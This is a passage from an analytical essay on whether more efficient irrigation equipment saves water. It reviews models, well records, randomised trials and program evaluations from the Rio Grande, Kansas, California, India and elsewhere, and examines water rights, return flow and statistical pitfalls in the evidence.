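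That conclusion depends on the crop already having enough water. In another of their examples, the farm can get only 70% of the irrigation it needs. New equipment still reduces the farm's withdrawal, but the crop consumes more than before, even after the cost of water goes up. On a fixed area, ε may therefore be close to zero for a well-watered crop and much higher for an under-watered one, so an average elasticity such as 0.48 describes neither farm well.

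The formula also treats efficiency as a fixed property of the equipment. In the model by Berbel and colleagues, a crop that gets far less water than it needs uses all the water applied, even from furrows. New equipment would then raise *e* by less than the usual figures of 60% for furrows and 95% for drip suggest. Most farms short of water probably still waste some of it and grow crops that could use what they save.

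The energy needed to run drip or sprinklers may also raise the price *p*. If it raised *p* by half, a unit of useful water on the invented field would cost the same as before. The price effect would then disappear, although the farmer might still want more water for a more profitable crop. If a whole region expanded its harvest, crop prices might fall, which would make extra water less attractive.

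Many farmers pay a flat fee for water, so an extra unit costs them nothing. More efficient equipment can't make that unit cheaper, but they also have no financial reason to use less. *Inefficient Water Pricing and Incentives for Conservation* (Chakravorty, Dar and Emerick, 2023) reports two randomised trials in Bangladesh, which found that a water-saving technology saved water only when farmers paid for each additional unit. Encouraging farmers to switch voluntarily to hourly pumping charges did not save any water.

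It is unclear whether better irrigation equipment makes farmers more or less sensitive to the price of water. Berbel and colleagues argue that it makes them less sensitive, in which case a water charge would become less effective as the equipment spread. But Pronti and Berbel (2024), in *Water Demand Elasticity in Agriculture*, analysed water use in an irrigation district in northern Italy and found that farmers with efficient systems responded more to price.

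### Rights to withdraw, not to consume

In dry regions, a legal entitlement often limits how much water farmers take before price does. This contradicts perhaps the biggest assumption, that farmers can take as much water as they are willing to pay for. A farmer who wanted more water than the entitlement allowed already has a use for the water that new equipment frees.

Suppose the invented farm has a right to 100 units and keeps withdrawing all of them. At 90% efficiency, its crops transpire 90 units, 5 evaporate and 5 return to the river. Depletion rises 36%, from 70 units to 95, while the farm's meter reading stays the same. The farmer can use the freed water by irrigating 50% more land or by growing crops that need more water on the same land. The right caps withdrawal at 100 units, which limits the increase in depletion but does not prevent it.

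The main system of water law in the western United States, *prior appropriation*, gives stronger rights to users who claimed their water earlier. According to Choices (2017), an agricultural economics magazine, the right to divert water for "beneficial use" dates to the 19th century, when land and water were abundant and the government wanted more farming. Casado Pérez explains that the law defines each right by the volume diverted, so farmers may consume as much of that water as their equipment allows. The state can also take away unused rights. Farmers may therefore lose their right to water they leave in the river. If they spread it over another field instead, they keep the right and have a bigger harvest to sell.

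The US Supreme Court ruled on this in 2011, in *Montana v. Wyoming*. The two states had agreed in 1950 on how to share the Yellowstone River, and Montana later complained that too little water was reaching it, partly because Wyoming's farmers had switched to sprinklers and were consuming more. The Court held that farmers could change their irrigation methods even if they consumed more water. Casado Pérez argues that this lets upstream farmers take water that others have relied on for decades, without any test of whether the upstream farmers' extra profit exceeds the others' loss.

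Farmers on the Rio Grande appear to understand their rights similarly. In interviews reported in Chicago Policy Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Subsidized Irrigation Conservation* (2015), they treated their right as a limit on the water they applied rather than the water they depleted. The researchers expected them to use the rest of their allowance on additional land unless administrators were vigilant. Official limits can encourage that reading. In southern New Mexico, farmers with groundwater rights may apply 4.5 feet (about 1.4 metres) of river water and groundwater combined to each acre, according to Circle of Blue's *In these dry times groundwater rescues New Mexico farmers*. A farmer who uses drip irrigation can apply well under 4.5 feet and still consume more water than a neighbour who floods.

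Fear of losing a water right explains very little of farmers' use of the freed water in Kansas, the one place where researchers have measured this effect. Li and Zhao (2018), in *Rebound Effects of New Irrigation Technologies*, studied Kansas farmers who adopted sprinklers that release water at low pressure close to the crop. These farmers had an incentive to apply a small amount of water just to keep a water right, but the resulting waste was insignificant.

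The size of the water right mattered much more. Farmers with larger rights used more water and generally showed a larger rebound, and two-thirds of their additional use came from irrigating more land. Li and Zhao estimate that cutting rights by 10% would reduce water use by 5% in the long run. Many farmers therefore seem to leave part of their right unused until better equipment makes using it worthwhile, and cutting only that unused part saves no water.

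The law can also reward real savings. Some states let farmers keep or sell the water they conserve. Casado Pérez notes that these laws count only water that is truly conserved, so new equipment that raises consumption does not qualify. But other state and federal programmes pay for new equipment without checking how it affects consumption.

### Drip subsidies on the Rio Grande

*Water conservation in irrigation can increase water use* (Ward and Pulido-Velazquez, 2008) combines hydrology, farm economics and water law in a model of the Upper Rio Grande, a dry basin shared by Colorado, New Mexico and Texas. ENN reports that engineers, farm consultants and water officials had warned Ward that drip irrigation was using up more of the region's groundwater. Ward dismissed the idea at first, then built the model with Pulido-Velazquez to test it.

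They simulated government subsidies covering part of the cost of installing drip irrigation. At the highest subsidy, farmers in the irrigation district applied about 49 million cubic metres less water a year. According to ENN, the district still ended up about 45 million cubic metres short, because less water seeped back into the ground and the higher-yielding crops used more. *Farming with drip irrigation consumes more water* (Boxall, 2008) reports that Ward wanted officials to measure water use by how much leaves the basin instead of how much is pumped.

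Brinegar and Ward then tested the policy in more detail with a similar model of the same basin. They assumed that drip cost $2,500 an acre to install, or $364 a year over ten years at 7.5% interest. They raised the subsidy for the Elephant Butte district from nothing to the full cost in steps of 10%. The table gives yearly averages for the district over a simulated 20 years. The row for water not consumed is the difference between the two rows above it.

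| | No subsidy | Full subsidy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land under drip (hectares) | 8,000 | 26,700 | +234% |
| All irrigated land (hectares) | 34,700 | 36,100 | +4% |
| Applied water (million m³) | 464 | 366 | −21% |
| Crop consumption (million m³) | 235 | 268 | +14% |
| Applied water not consumed (million m³) | 229 | 98 | −57% |
| Farm income ($ million) | 46.8 | 60.6 | +29% |

Only about 30% of the additional consumption came from the additional land, and the rest came from higher consumption per hectare. A subsidy of 10% or 20% had little effect. Applied water fell most, by about 12%, when the subsidy rose from 30% to 40% and drip irrigation became profitable for alfalfa. Pecan growers gained little at any subsidy level, partly because their water was already cheap.

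The figures resemble those for the invented field with an elasticity of about 0.35. The share of applied water that crops consumed rose from 51% to 73%, while total consumption rose by 14%. This shows that consumption can rise while applied water falls sharply, without any extreme assumption about behaviour. It does not provide an estimate of ε, because the subsidy itself persuaded farmers to change equipment.

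Brinegar and Ward report that the drip irrigation subsidy raised the basin's total benefits from water, including farming, city use and reservoir recreation, from $669 million to $684 million a year. That $15 million increase appears to leave out the cost to taxpayers. Paying $364 for each of the 66,100 acres under drip would cost about $24 million a year, $9 million more than the gain. The model's design also gives reason to expect a loss. It searches for the most valuable plan at every subsidy level, including zero, so paying farmers to depart from the unsubsidised plan should not create value once the payment counts as a cost. Benefits outside the model, such as less fertiliser in the river, might still justify the subsidy, but we can't conclude from the $15 million increase that the nation gains.

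The model's other assumptions affect the water results more directly:

- Brinegar and Ward treat practically all the water applied by drip as consumed, compared with about half under flood irrigation. With so little drainage, replacing flood with drip almost has to reduce return flow sharply.
- They took yields, costs and water use under drip from interviews with local growers who already used it. Growers who adopt early may get better results than those who come in later for a subsidy.
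- The model counts evapotranspiration from crops but not from wild plants along the river. If some of the lost return flow had been feeding those plants, total depletion would rise by less than crop consumption.
- It maximises the total value of water across farms, cities and reservoirs over the whole period, as a smoothly working water market would. Real farmers do not know 20 years of prices and river flows in advance, and many cannot easily trade their water.
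- Every aquifer and reservoir must end the period at least as full as it began, and Mexico must receive the 74 million cubic metres a year that a treaty promises it. The model therefore cannot show a permanent fall in the aquifer, which was what Ward's informants feared.

Soon after the 2008 study appeared, Mahbub Alam, an irrigation specialist at Kansas State University, told ENN that its conclusion was "an absurd proposition". He objected that return flow carries farm chemicals and so is worth less than clean water left in the stream. That is a fair point about the water's value, but the chemicals do not change how much water leaves the basin. Charles Burt, who ran an irrigation research centre in California, agreed with Ward about that state but said drip irrigation might well reduce consumption in Kansas and Texas, where many farmers would be replacing pivots that lose a lot of water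 to evaporation.

Dagnino and Ward (2012), in *Economics of Agricultural Water Conservation*, later studied part of the Rio Grande basin and again found that drip subsidies reduce applied water but can increase depletion. Ward is an author of all three studies, which cover the same region and share much of their reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be. The studies' results are predictions of what farmers would do if they responded to costs and profits as expected. Testing those predictions requires records of what farmers pumped before and after they changed equipment.

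## Did farmers who adopted efficient equipment use more water?

Kansas keeps some of the world's most detailed records of farm pumping. For each well, a state database lists the amount pumped, the crops grown and the type of irrigation equipment. Economists have used these records to check whether farmers with more efficient equipment pumped more, but their conclusions differ. Pfeiffer and Lin (2010), in *Does Efficient Irrigation Technology Lead to Reduced Groundwater Extraction?*, concluded that better sprinklers had increased pumping. Cameron-Harp and Hendricks (2025), in *Efficiency and Water Use*, found no significant evidence of a Jevons paradox and argued that a common statistical method can make a saving look like an increase.

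### Dropped nozzles in western Kansas

Farmers in western Kansas pump from the Ogallala aquifer. By 1996 many had already replaced flood irrigation with center pivots, and over the next ten years the main change was fitting them with dropped nozzles, which hang just above the crop. State and federal programmes paid up to 75% of the cost of more efficient equipment and allocated more than $5.5 million to farmers between 1998 and 2005.

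Crops are usually assumed to use about 70% of the water from flood irrigation, 85% from a standard pivot and 90% from a pivot with dropped nozzles. Converting a standard pivot to dropped nozzles should therefore cut the water needed for the same crop by about 6%, a saving that a small change in what farmers grow could cancel.

Pfeiffer and Lin studied about 20,000 wells a year from 1996 to 2005. They estimated which crops farmers chose, how much land they gave to each and how much water they then pumped. The table compares pivots with flood irrigation, after adjusting for factors such as soil, rainfall, energy prices and the size of the water right. The middle row is the difference between the other two.

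| Thousand m³ per well per year, compared with flood | Standard pivot | Dropped nozzles |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping for the same crops | −19.0 | −13.7 |
| Effect of growing different crops | +24.0 | +23.5 |
| Total pumping | +5.0 | +9.8 |

The average well pumped about 159,000 m³ a year, so the totals are increases of 3% and 6%. For the same crops, pivots used less water than flood irrigation. But farmers with pivots planted about 10 more hectares of maize per well, and maize needs a lot of water.

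Pfeiffer and Lin stress that these are correlations. A farmer who already plans to grow more maize may buy a pivot to do so, in which case the pivot did not cause the extra pumping.

The comparison between the two kinds of pivot is more relevant to the subsidies, because most of the equipment changes in those years added dropped nozzles to pivots. The well records do not show a clear increase in water use from this change. The effect of different crops is almost the same in both columns, so farmers with dropped nozzles did not grow crops that needed more water than those grown under standard pivots. The whole gap comes from pumping for the same crops, and Pfeiffer and Lin report that it was not statistically significant. Dropped nozzles did not visibly save water on these wells, but a Jevons paradox would require water use to have increased.

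### What the county subsidies add

To find out whether the nozzles caused extra pumping, Pfeiffer and Lin used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects pumping only by changing how many farmers adopt the equipment. Their instrument was the subsidy money each county received per acre of farmland. If counties with more money per acre adopted more dropped nozzles and also pumped more, the nozzles would be the likely reason, provided that counties did not get more money because they pumped heavily.

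The 2010 draft reports that raising the share of land under dropped nozzles by 1% leads to 1.7% more pumping, but its other figures do not support that percentage. Pfeiffer and Lin put the increase for an average county at about 10.9 million m³, about 13% of what such a county pumped. Their model estimates the depth of water pumped per acre, not a percentage. By that measure, putting an acre under dropped nozzles adds about 560 mm of pumping, although the average irrigated acre in these counties received only about 270 mm.

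Changing the nozzles can hardly triple the water a field receives. One possible explanation is that the model compared dropped nozzles partly with unirrigated land. Pfeiffer and Lin meant to compare them with standard pivots, but they measured each type of equipment as a share of all farmland, and farmers irrigated only about 15% of that. Unless another variable in the model accounted for the unirrigated land, the estimated effect of dropped nozzles would include the extra water used in counties with more irrigation of any kind. The same model estimates that flood irrigation adds about 430 mm compared with standard pivots, which fits this explanation.

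The instrument has a related weakness. Counties with a lot of irrigation have more equipment to subsidise and pump more with or without a subsidy. Pfeiffer and Lin allowed for the amount of farmland in each county and the fall in its water table, but neither measures how much irrigation equipment the county already had. It is also unclear how much the money changed farmers' decisions. Another $1,000 for a county raises a farmer's chance of adopting dropped nozzles by 1 percentage point in one of their models and by 0.04 points in another.

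These problems are in the draft and may not affect the version published in a journal four years later. In that version, which has the same title, Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell (2014) again conclude that converting to dropped nozzles increased pumping on average, "in part due to shifting crop patterns". Crop changes play a smaller role in the draft's county model than that phrase might suggest, since about 85% of the estimated increase comes from pumping more for a given mix of crops.

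### How a saving can look like an increase

The later dispute concerns *two-way fixed effects*, a common method for analysing records of many farms over many years. The method adjusts for permanent differences between farms, such as sandier soil, and for changes that affect every farm in the same year, such as a drought. Any remaining difference in water use between farms with and without the new equipment should then be due to the equipment.

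This method works well if all the adopters change equipment in the same year and the other farms never change theirs. In practice, farms adopt at different times, and the method then uses earlier adopters as a comparison for later ones.

Suppose two farms each use 10 units of water a year. New equipment cuts a farm's water use by 1 unit in its first year of use, 3 in the second and 5 in the third, perhaps because the farmer is learning how to run it. Farm A adopts the equipment in year 1 and farm B in year 2.

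| Water use | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm A | 10 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Farm B | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |

In year 1, A's use falls by 1 unit while B's stays the same, so the comparison correctly shows a saving of 1 unit. In year 2, B adopts the equipment and its use also falls by 1 unit. But A's use falls by another 2 units that year, so the equipment seems to have raised B's use by 1 unit.

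With data for years 0 to 2, two-way fixed effects averages the saving of 1 and the false increase of 1, giving an estimated effect of zero. With year 3 included, the estimate becomes an increase in water use of a third of a unit. In reality, both farms used less water in every year they had the equipment, by an average of 2.6 units.

Cameron-Harp and Hendricks examined two changes in irrigation technology and showed that two-way fixed effects gave the wrong sign for the effect on withdrawal. When they used an estimator designed for farms that adopt at different times, the apparent Jevons paradox disappeared. Such estimators compare new adopters only with farms that have not adopted yet, which in the invented case means using only year 1.

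The same fault can also hide a rebound. Suppose A's use fell by 1 unit in the first year, then rose to 3 units above its old level in the second because the farmer planted a crop that needs more water. A's use would rise by 4 units in year 2, so B, whose use falls by 1 that year, would seem to save 5 compared with A. Irrigation might follow this pattern, since it takes time to change crops or prepare more land. The direction of the error depends on what farmers do in the years after they adopt. A false increase like the one Cameron-Harp and Hendricks describe probably requires farmers' water use to keep falling for a while after adoption.

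*A Clean SWEEP?* (Picciotto, 2025) describes this as a possible source of bias in two earlier Kansas studies, one by Pfeiffer and Lin Lawell and the other by Li and Zhao. Li and Zhao found a larger rebound among farmers with larger water rights. That finding could hold even if their average effect is wrong, because it compares adopters with each other. But if farmers with large rights adopted earlier or took longer to adjust, the error could differ between the groups and affect that comparison too.

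The critique does not directly apply to the county model in the 2010 draft. Pfeiffer and Lin describe no fixed effects in that model, so it does not compare later adopters with earlier ones as the invented example does. Without fixed effects, however, the model has no general way to control for permanent differences between counties, and heavily irrigated counties will always pump more. The instrument therefore cannot make the draft's result reliable, although the model's faults are not the ones Cameron-Harp and Hendricks identified.

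After this exchange, the Kansas data are no longer strong evidence that efficient equipment increases pumping, but they do not prove that it delivers its full predicted saving. "No significant evidence" of a paradox is compatible with a small increase in pumping that the data cannot distinguish from zero. It is also compatible with a rebound of, say, 60%, in which case farmers would pump less but save only 40% of the water engineers had predicted. In slides on water policy, Cameron-Harp still cites the 2014 article as evidence that adoption can raise total extraction, and argues that a subsidy does not conserve water unless something else limits total extraction.

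Both sides in this dispute measured withdrawal, not depletion. The difference may be small for dropped nozzles, because they mainly reduce evaporation and drift, and water lost that way does not return to the aquifer. The difference matters more when a farmer moves from flood irrigation to a pivot, because less water may then return to the aquifer even if the well meter shows no change.

### Funded and unfunded farms in California

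California's State Water Efficiency and Enhancement Program (SWEEP) has spent over $123 million on more than 1,100 irrigation projects since 2014. To qualify, farmers must calculate in advance that their project could reduce both water and energy use. The state estimates that the projects save 144,545 acre-feet (178 million m³) of water a year.

Picciotto compared farms that received the money with farms that applied but did not receive it, which partly addresses the problem that volunteers differ from other farmers. Picciotto also cites an earlier study of a large federal subsidy programme by Wallander and Hand (2011). Participants in that programme seemed to irrigate more land and use more water, but the differences were no longer significant once Wallander and Hand compared them with similar farmers outside it.

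SWEEP regularly runs out of money, so its unfunded applicants make a good comparison group. From 2018, a project needed 30 points out of 50 to be eligible, and unfunded applicants averaged 38.5, compared with 42 for funded ones. Picciotto matched about 560 funded applicants with unfunded ones from the same year and region that had similar scores, soils, water sources and past water use. Picciotto then estimated each farm's consumption of irrigation water for up to four years after the application by subtracting the rain that crops could use from satellite estimates of evapotranspiration.

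On average, the funding made no significant difference to crops or water consumption. The estimated effect on consumption is an increase of less than 1 mm a year, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 25 mm to a rise of 26 mm. The funded applicants had predicted savings of about 326 mm.

If every project covered the average 152 acres, a fall of 25 mm would save about 17 million m³ a year across the programme, roughly a tenth of the state's estimate. That is close to the largest real saving consistent with Picciotto's average result. The state could still be right that farms now apply less water, because return flow may have fallen by almost as much.

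The effect varied by type of project. Projects that included drip or other micro-irrigation reduced consumption by up to 55 mm a year, about 8%. Those without it increased consumption by up to 43 mm, which almost cancelled out the saving in the overall average. The reduction with drip differs from the Rio Grande models, in which drip raises consumption, and from Burt's view that it does so in California too. Local conditions, such as the kind of irrigation that drip replaced, may explain the difference. The result could also be partly due to chance, because Picciotto divided the applicants in several ways, and when the overall effect is close to zero, a fall in one group tends to come with a rise in the other.

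Water source also mattered. Compared with similar unfunded farms, funded farms with access to surface water moved towards crops that need more water, while those that used only groundwater showed no change. Picciotto connects this with California's "beneficial use" rule. Yet the farms that changed crops did not consume more water. They may have scheduled irrigation better, or the crop figures may overstate the change, because Picciotto used each crop's typical water need in its county rather than measuring what each farm's crops required.

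Two features of the study could make a real effect look like zero:

- Some unfunded applicants may have bought the equipment anyway. The study would then compare two groups with much the same equipment and find no difference, even if the equipment itself changed water use a great deal. Picciotto is testing this by comparing applicants with farms that never applied.
- Some of the equipment was not yet running. Farmers who won funding in 2018 had until March 2021 to finish their projects, and those funded in 2021 had until June 2024, but the satellite records end in 2023.

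SWEEP is also closer to precision irrigation than the Kansas nozzles are. About three-quarters of the projects included soil-moisture sensors, and more than half included flow meters. But Picciotto did not estimate the effect of the sensors separately, and most projects installed several technologies at once. Only 65 funded projects included automated valves or irrigation control, so the results provide very little evidence about what happens when software controls how much water is applied.

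### A randomised trial in southern India

In *Efficient Irrigation and Water Conservation*, Fishman, Giné and Jacoby avoided self-selection by running a randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They encouraged one group of well owners to adopt drip irrigation through a subsidy scheme and left a control group to carry on as before.

According to a Tel Aviv University summary, after three years the two groups did not differ in how much groundwater they pumped. The drip group grew more horticultural crops and made more profit. It also passed more of its water to adjacent plots, mostly by selling it.

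The offer changed farmers' crops and profits, but there was no difference in pumping. This fits with the price of water there, since pumping an extra unit costs the farmer nothing, as in the Bangladeshi villages where Chakravorty and colleagues found no water saving. Drip irrigation may have reduced the water a farmer in Andhra Pradesh needed for a given crop, but the farmer had no reason to pump less while a neighbour was willing to buy the surplus.

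The result also depends on where water use is measured. Suppose a farmer pumps 100 units, needs only 60 of them after switching to drip, and sells the other 40. A meter on the drip field would show a saving of 40%, and a meter at the well would show none. Across the whole village, total pumping might have fallen if the neighbours bought this water instead of pumping from their own wells. If they used it on land that had previously depended on rain, the village's crops would consume more, and less water would drain back to the aquifer from the drip fields.

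### Shared aquifers in western India

A much larger Indian programme, Atal Bhujal Yojana, also had no measurable effect on groundwater extraction on average. It has run since March 2020, with a budget of $1.35 billion for 227 subdistricts in seven states, and mainly adds to existing subsidies for drip and similar equipment. Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz (2025), in *Climate Maladaptation and the Commons*, compared changes in extraction inside and outside the programme.

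Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz expected the result to depend on how widely farmers share their groundwater. Pumping lowers the water table both beneath the well and around it. Where water flows easily through the rock, the drop spreads under many neighbours' land, so a farmer who leaves water in the ground keeps only a small part of the benefit. The researchers scored each subdistrict on how easily water moves through its aquifer and how densely farming households are clustered, then split the subdistricts at the median.

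| Effect of the programme | Less shared groundwater | More shared groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater extraction | −9.2% | +11.0% |
| Land growing more than one crop a year | No increase | +2.4 percentage points |
| Extraction in years of normal rain | Lower | Higher |
| Extraction in dry years | Higher | Lower |

The increase in extraction is statistically stronger than the decrease, which is significant only at the 10% level. Neither group of farmers sowed more land. Where groundwater was more widely shared, farmers grew extra crops on the same land, and the share of land with more than one crop a year rose by about a fifth. They also pumped more in ordinary years and less in droughts, when groundwater is most useful. Where groundwater was less widely shared, farmers did the opposite, as the programme's designers would have wanted.

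Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz describe the gap between the groups as a rebound of nearly 220%. They treat the 9.2% fall as the saving to expect everywhere. Farmers in those subdistricts may also have used some of the freed water, so the rebound figure measures a difference between places rather than the share of an engineer's forecast saving that farmers used up.

The explanation based on sharing is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. Wells also refill faster where water flows easily through the aquifer, so farmers there may have pumped more because their wells could supply an extra crop, rather than because their neighbours would share the depletion. Densely settled areas may also have better markets or smaller farms. The study provides good evidence that one kind of subsidy can reduce extraction in some places and raise it in others, but weaker evidence about why the effect differs.

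### What each comparison can isolate

These studies do not all estimate the same effect, because some compare different equipment and others compare farmers who received an offer or a grant with farmers who did not.

| Evidence | Comparison | What it can isolate | Water measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeiffer and Lin, wells | Wells with different equipment | A correlation between equipment and pumping | Withdrawal |
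| Pfeiffer and Lin, counties | Counties with more and less subsidy money | The effect of nozzles that the money led farmers to adopt, if it influenced pumping in no other way | Withdrawal |
| Cameron-Harp and Hendricks | Farms before and after adoption, set against suitable comparison farms | The effect of adoption over time, if both would otherwise have followed the same trend | Withdrawal |
| Picciotto | Funded and similar unfunded applicants | The effect of receiving a grant | Consumption |
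| Fishman and colleagues | Well owners with and without encouragement, at random | The effect of the subsidy offer | Withdrawal |
| Basavappa and Pommer Muñoz | Subdistricts inside and outside a programme | The effect of the programme, if both would otherwise have followed the same trend | Withdrawal |

A result of zero therefore means something different in each case. In California it could mean that the grants paid for equipment farmers would have installed anyway. In Andhra Pradesh the offer changed what farmers grew and sold, so zero means they found other uses for the water. In western India zero is the average of a fall and a rise in water use.

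None of these studies reports both withdrawal and consumption for the same farms, and both are needed to calculate how much return flow disappeared. Picciotto plans to estimate pumping in California from farms' electricity records and subtract consumption measured by satellite.

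## How often does efficient irrigation save water, and under what conditions?

Efficient irrigation seldom leaves more water for other users, according to the largest review of the subject, *Irrigation Technology and Water Conservation* (Pérez-Blanco, Hrast-Essenfelder and Perry, 2020). The review covered more than 230 theoretical and empirical papers. It concluded that the equipment can stabilise and raise farmers' incomes where water is scarce, but that governments should not treat it as a way to conserve water. *Agricultural water saving through technologies* (Pérez-Blanco, Loch and colleagues, 2021) gives the results as percentages.

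### What the review counted

To qualify, a paper had to study how farmers, groups of farmers or a regulator acting in the public interest respond to new technology. It also had to report the effect on profit, water consumption or net water savings. The technologies included drip lines, sprinklers, levelled fields and lined canals.

| Effect on water available elsewhere | Share of cases | Number, if out of 152 |
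|---|---|---|
| Fell | 70.4% | 107 |
| Rose (water saved) | 11.2% | 17 |
| No significant change | 12.5% | 19 |
| Ambiguous | 5.9% | 9 |

The percentages in the four rows appear to be out of 152 cases, not the 230 the review covers. 11.2% of 230 is 25.8, which can't be a count of cases, and 152 is the only total up to 230 that gives whole numbers in all four rows. Papers could qualify for the review by reporting profit or consumption alone, so probably only 152 cases reported what happened to water savings.

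Return flows were reusable in 214 of the 230 cases (93%), so reducing them in those places would usually take water from someone else.

### Why 70% is not a forecast

The table does not show that the next irrigation project has a 70% chance of reducing the water available to others, because the review mixes field studies with models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions. In Brinegar and Ward's Rio Grande model, for example, it was practically an assumption that drip would reduce return flow. More models with the same assumption would add little evidence.

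The cases are also not a random sample of projects. Researchers have more reason to study a river that is running short, or a subsidy that seems to have failed, than a project nobody complains about. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 projects reduce the water available to others. If researchers write up half of those 300 and a tenth of the other 700, they produce 150 studies of harmful projects and 70 of the rest. An accurate review of those studies would report harm in 68% of cases, although only 30% of all the projects caused it. Nobody knows how strong the real selection is, or whether it favors harmful projects at all.

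The percentages also weight small and large schemes equally, and they don't show how much water each scheme gained or lost.

Pérez-Blanco and colleagues recommend predicting a project's outcome from the distribution of results in similar past projects. A planner would then compare a drip project above a shared aquifer with other such projects, rather than with canal linings near the sea. The review's overall percentages can't predict how a particular project will turn out, but its 107 cases of harm are enough to show that savings aren't automatic.

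### Farms in the western United States

*Irrigated Agriculture* (2019), a report by the US Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reached a similar conclusion using different methods. It includes a computer model of one watershed and an analysis of farm surveys from 17 western states.

The model simulates maize farmers in a watershed in south-central Nebraska, using weather from 1986 to 2015 and seven soil types. Under the old schedule, the farmers applied a fixed amount of water at regular intervals and watered more times in dry years. Under the new schedule, they irrigated only when the crop's demand for water reached a threshold, as a farmer with soil-moisture sensors might.

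Under the new irrigation schedule, the simulated farmers applied much less water and harvested about as much maize. Evapotranspiration rose slightly on some soils and fell slightly on others, while return flow to streams dropped. The farms pumped groundwater, so the new schedule left more water in the aquifer, but because evapotranspiration hardly changed, most of that gain had to come from water that would otherwise have drained from the fields. When the farmers also converted rangeland to irrigated maize, evapotranspiration rose markedly.

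GAO ran one of the few tests of better scheduling rather than better pipes and nozzles, but it tested a scheduling rule in a model, not a controller on a working farm. It also warns that the results don't apply to other places.

The surveys covered farms that had replied at least twice between 1998 and 2013. GAO compared the water they applied per acre before and after a change of equipment, for 15 crops:

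- Farms that moved from gravity irrigation (flood or furrow) to sprinklers showed no significant reduction for any crop.
- Orchards and vineyards used less water per acre after changing to micro-irrigation (drip and similar systems), whether from gravity or from sprinklers.
- Vegetable growers used less after changing from sprinklers to micro-irrigation, but not after changing from gravity.
- Low-pressure sprinklers came with higher yields of maize, cotton and sorghum, but generally with no significant change in water per acre.

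These comparisons hold the crop constant and measure water per acre, so they exclude switching to crops that need more water and irrigating more land, the two responses usually blamed when efficient irrigation doesn't save water. Reductions were still uncommon. Farmers may have used the better equipment to raise yields. Poor data may also have made modest reductions hard to detect, since farmers reported their own water use, and a US Department of Agriculture official told GAO that they may not know how much they apply. Where applied water did fall, as in the orchards, the surveys don't show whether consumption fell too.

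The regional totals look more encouraging. In 1998, gravity systems watered about as much land in these states as sprinklers and micro-irrigation did. By 2013, sprinklers and micro-irrigation covered about 12 million hectares, gravity systems covered about 5 million, and total applied water had fallen. But crops, prices and water supplies also changed over those 15 years, so the decline can't be credited to the equipment alone.

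One specialist GAO consulted said nobody could demonstrate that the technology saves any volume of water, and another disagreed. GAO's evidence that farmers pump more after adopting efficient equipment included two Kansas studies whose method other economists have since challenged, but its policy advice doesn't depend on them. GAO suggests that if Congress promotes efficient equipment or soil sensors, it may need to combine them with agreements that reward farmers for conserving water.

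### What has to be true for a basin to gain

Whether new equipment saves water comes down to a subtraction:

real saving = fall in unrecoverable losses − rise in crop transpiration

The formula excludes usable return flow because the basin never lost that water. In the hypothetical field example from earlier sections, even a modest rise in transpiration turned the saving into a loss.

**Efficient irrigation can save water when the water previously lost was unrecoverable.** Pérez-Blanco and colleagues give the example of a modernised centre-pivot that delivers water close to the soil, which avoids losses to wind and wet leaves. The farm can then grow the same crop with about 20% less water. If it withdraws 20% less, it saves water. If it withdraws as much as before, it can irrigate 25% more land. This saves no water, but it doesn't harm other users, because the extra crop uses water that used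 to evaporate.

Such a loss has been documented to shrink in the oasis in north-west China, but the expansion of farmland there outweighed the gain. A US Department of Agriculture official told GAO that cotton in west Texas can yield more while evapotranspiration falls. That is possible if less water evaporates from the soil, but the official's remark is much weaker evidence than a water account would be.

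Efficient irrigation can save water when demand barely responds to it. California's grant programme is the closest example with measured consumption. On average, the grants did not significantly change what farmers grew, and projects with drip or other micro-irrigation reduced consumption somewhat, though that may be partly chance. Even when demand stays flat, the basin gains nothing if other users were already recovering all the water the field lost.

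Efficient irrigation is more likely to save water when it comes with a limit on water use. Where the reviewed studies found savings, Pérez-Blanco and colleagues attribute them largely to quotas or charges that accompanied the equipment. Contracts can also limit water use. In a pilot programme on the Colorado River, the Bureau of Reclamation and four city water suppliers tested paying farmers to leave fields temporarily unplanted, give crops less water or grow different crops. All three measures can directly reduce water consumption, and GAO reports that farmers were interested. The pilot is better evidence that such limits are workable than of how much water they save.

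Equipment has a different role under a limit, as the invented field shows. Suppose the authorities cut its withdrawal from 100 units to 66.7. With the old equipment, crop transpiration would fall from 60 units to about 40, and depletion from 70 to 46.7. With the new equipment, the crop would keep its 60 units and depletion would be 63.3. The limit actually saves more water if the farmer keeps the old equipment, but the harvest then suffers badly. (This assumes that the old system still wastes the same share of a smaller supply.)

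### Whose water counts as saved?

Bruce Lankford, who has worked on irrigation in southern Africa since the 1980s, argues that researchers treat a useful warning as a universal law. In *Resolving the paradoxes of irrigation efficiency*, Lankford (2023) accepts that higher efficiency can raise depletion but objects that people blame efficiency for changes with other causes. The citrus orchards Lankford visited in South Africa's Mpumalanga province in the 1980s already used water carefully, yet 40 years later citrus there had expanded greatly, so the growers could not have got all the extra water by fixing leaky systems. Lankford thinks part of it came from informal sources, which include farm ponds and local boreholes, and part from losses that had never been useful to anyone.

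Lankford built a spreadsheet model that follows water through the original irrigated land, any land the farmers add, and land that neighbours irrigate with the return flow. In the basic example, irrigation efficiency on 400 hectares rises from 45% to 85%, and the farmers withdraw only the water that land still needs. The figures for the neighbours after the change are calculated from the model's published ratios.

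| Million m³ in the dry season | At 45% | At 85% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 4.20 | 2.22 | −47% |
| Depletion on the original land | 2.81 | 2.02 | −28% |
| Depletion on the neighbours' land | 1.04 | 0.15 | −86% |
| Total depletion | 3.85 | 2.17 | −44% |

On the original land alone, the real saving (28%) appears much smaller than the cut in withdrawal (47%), as the usual account of the paradox predicts. Across the whole area, the two are almost equal. Lankford concludes from this that cuts in withdrawal should not be dismissed as "paper" savings, and argues that they nearly always reduce depletion.

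But the neighbours account for more than half of the total saving. They had been irrigating 198 hectares with return flow, and there is now enough for only about 29. Total depletion has fallen and the river has more water in it, but the neighbours' crops consume less because they have lost their water, not because of better technology. If the neighbours could take their old 1.04 million m³ straight from the river instead, the total saving would shrink from 44% to about 21%.

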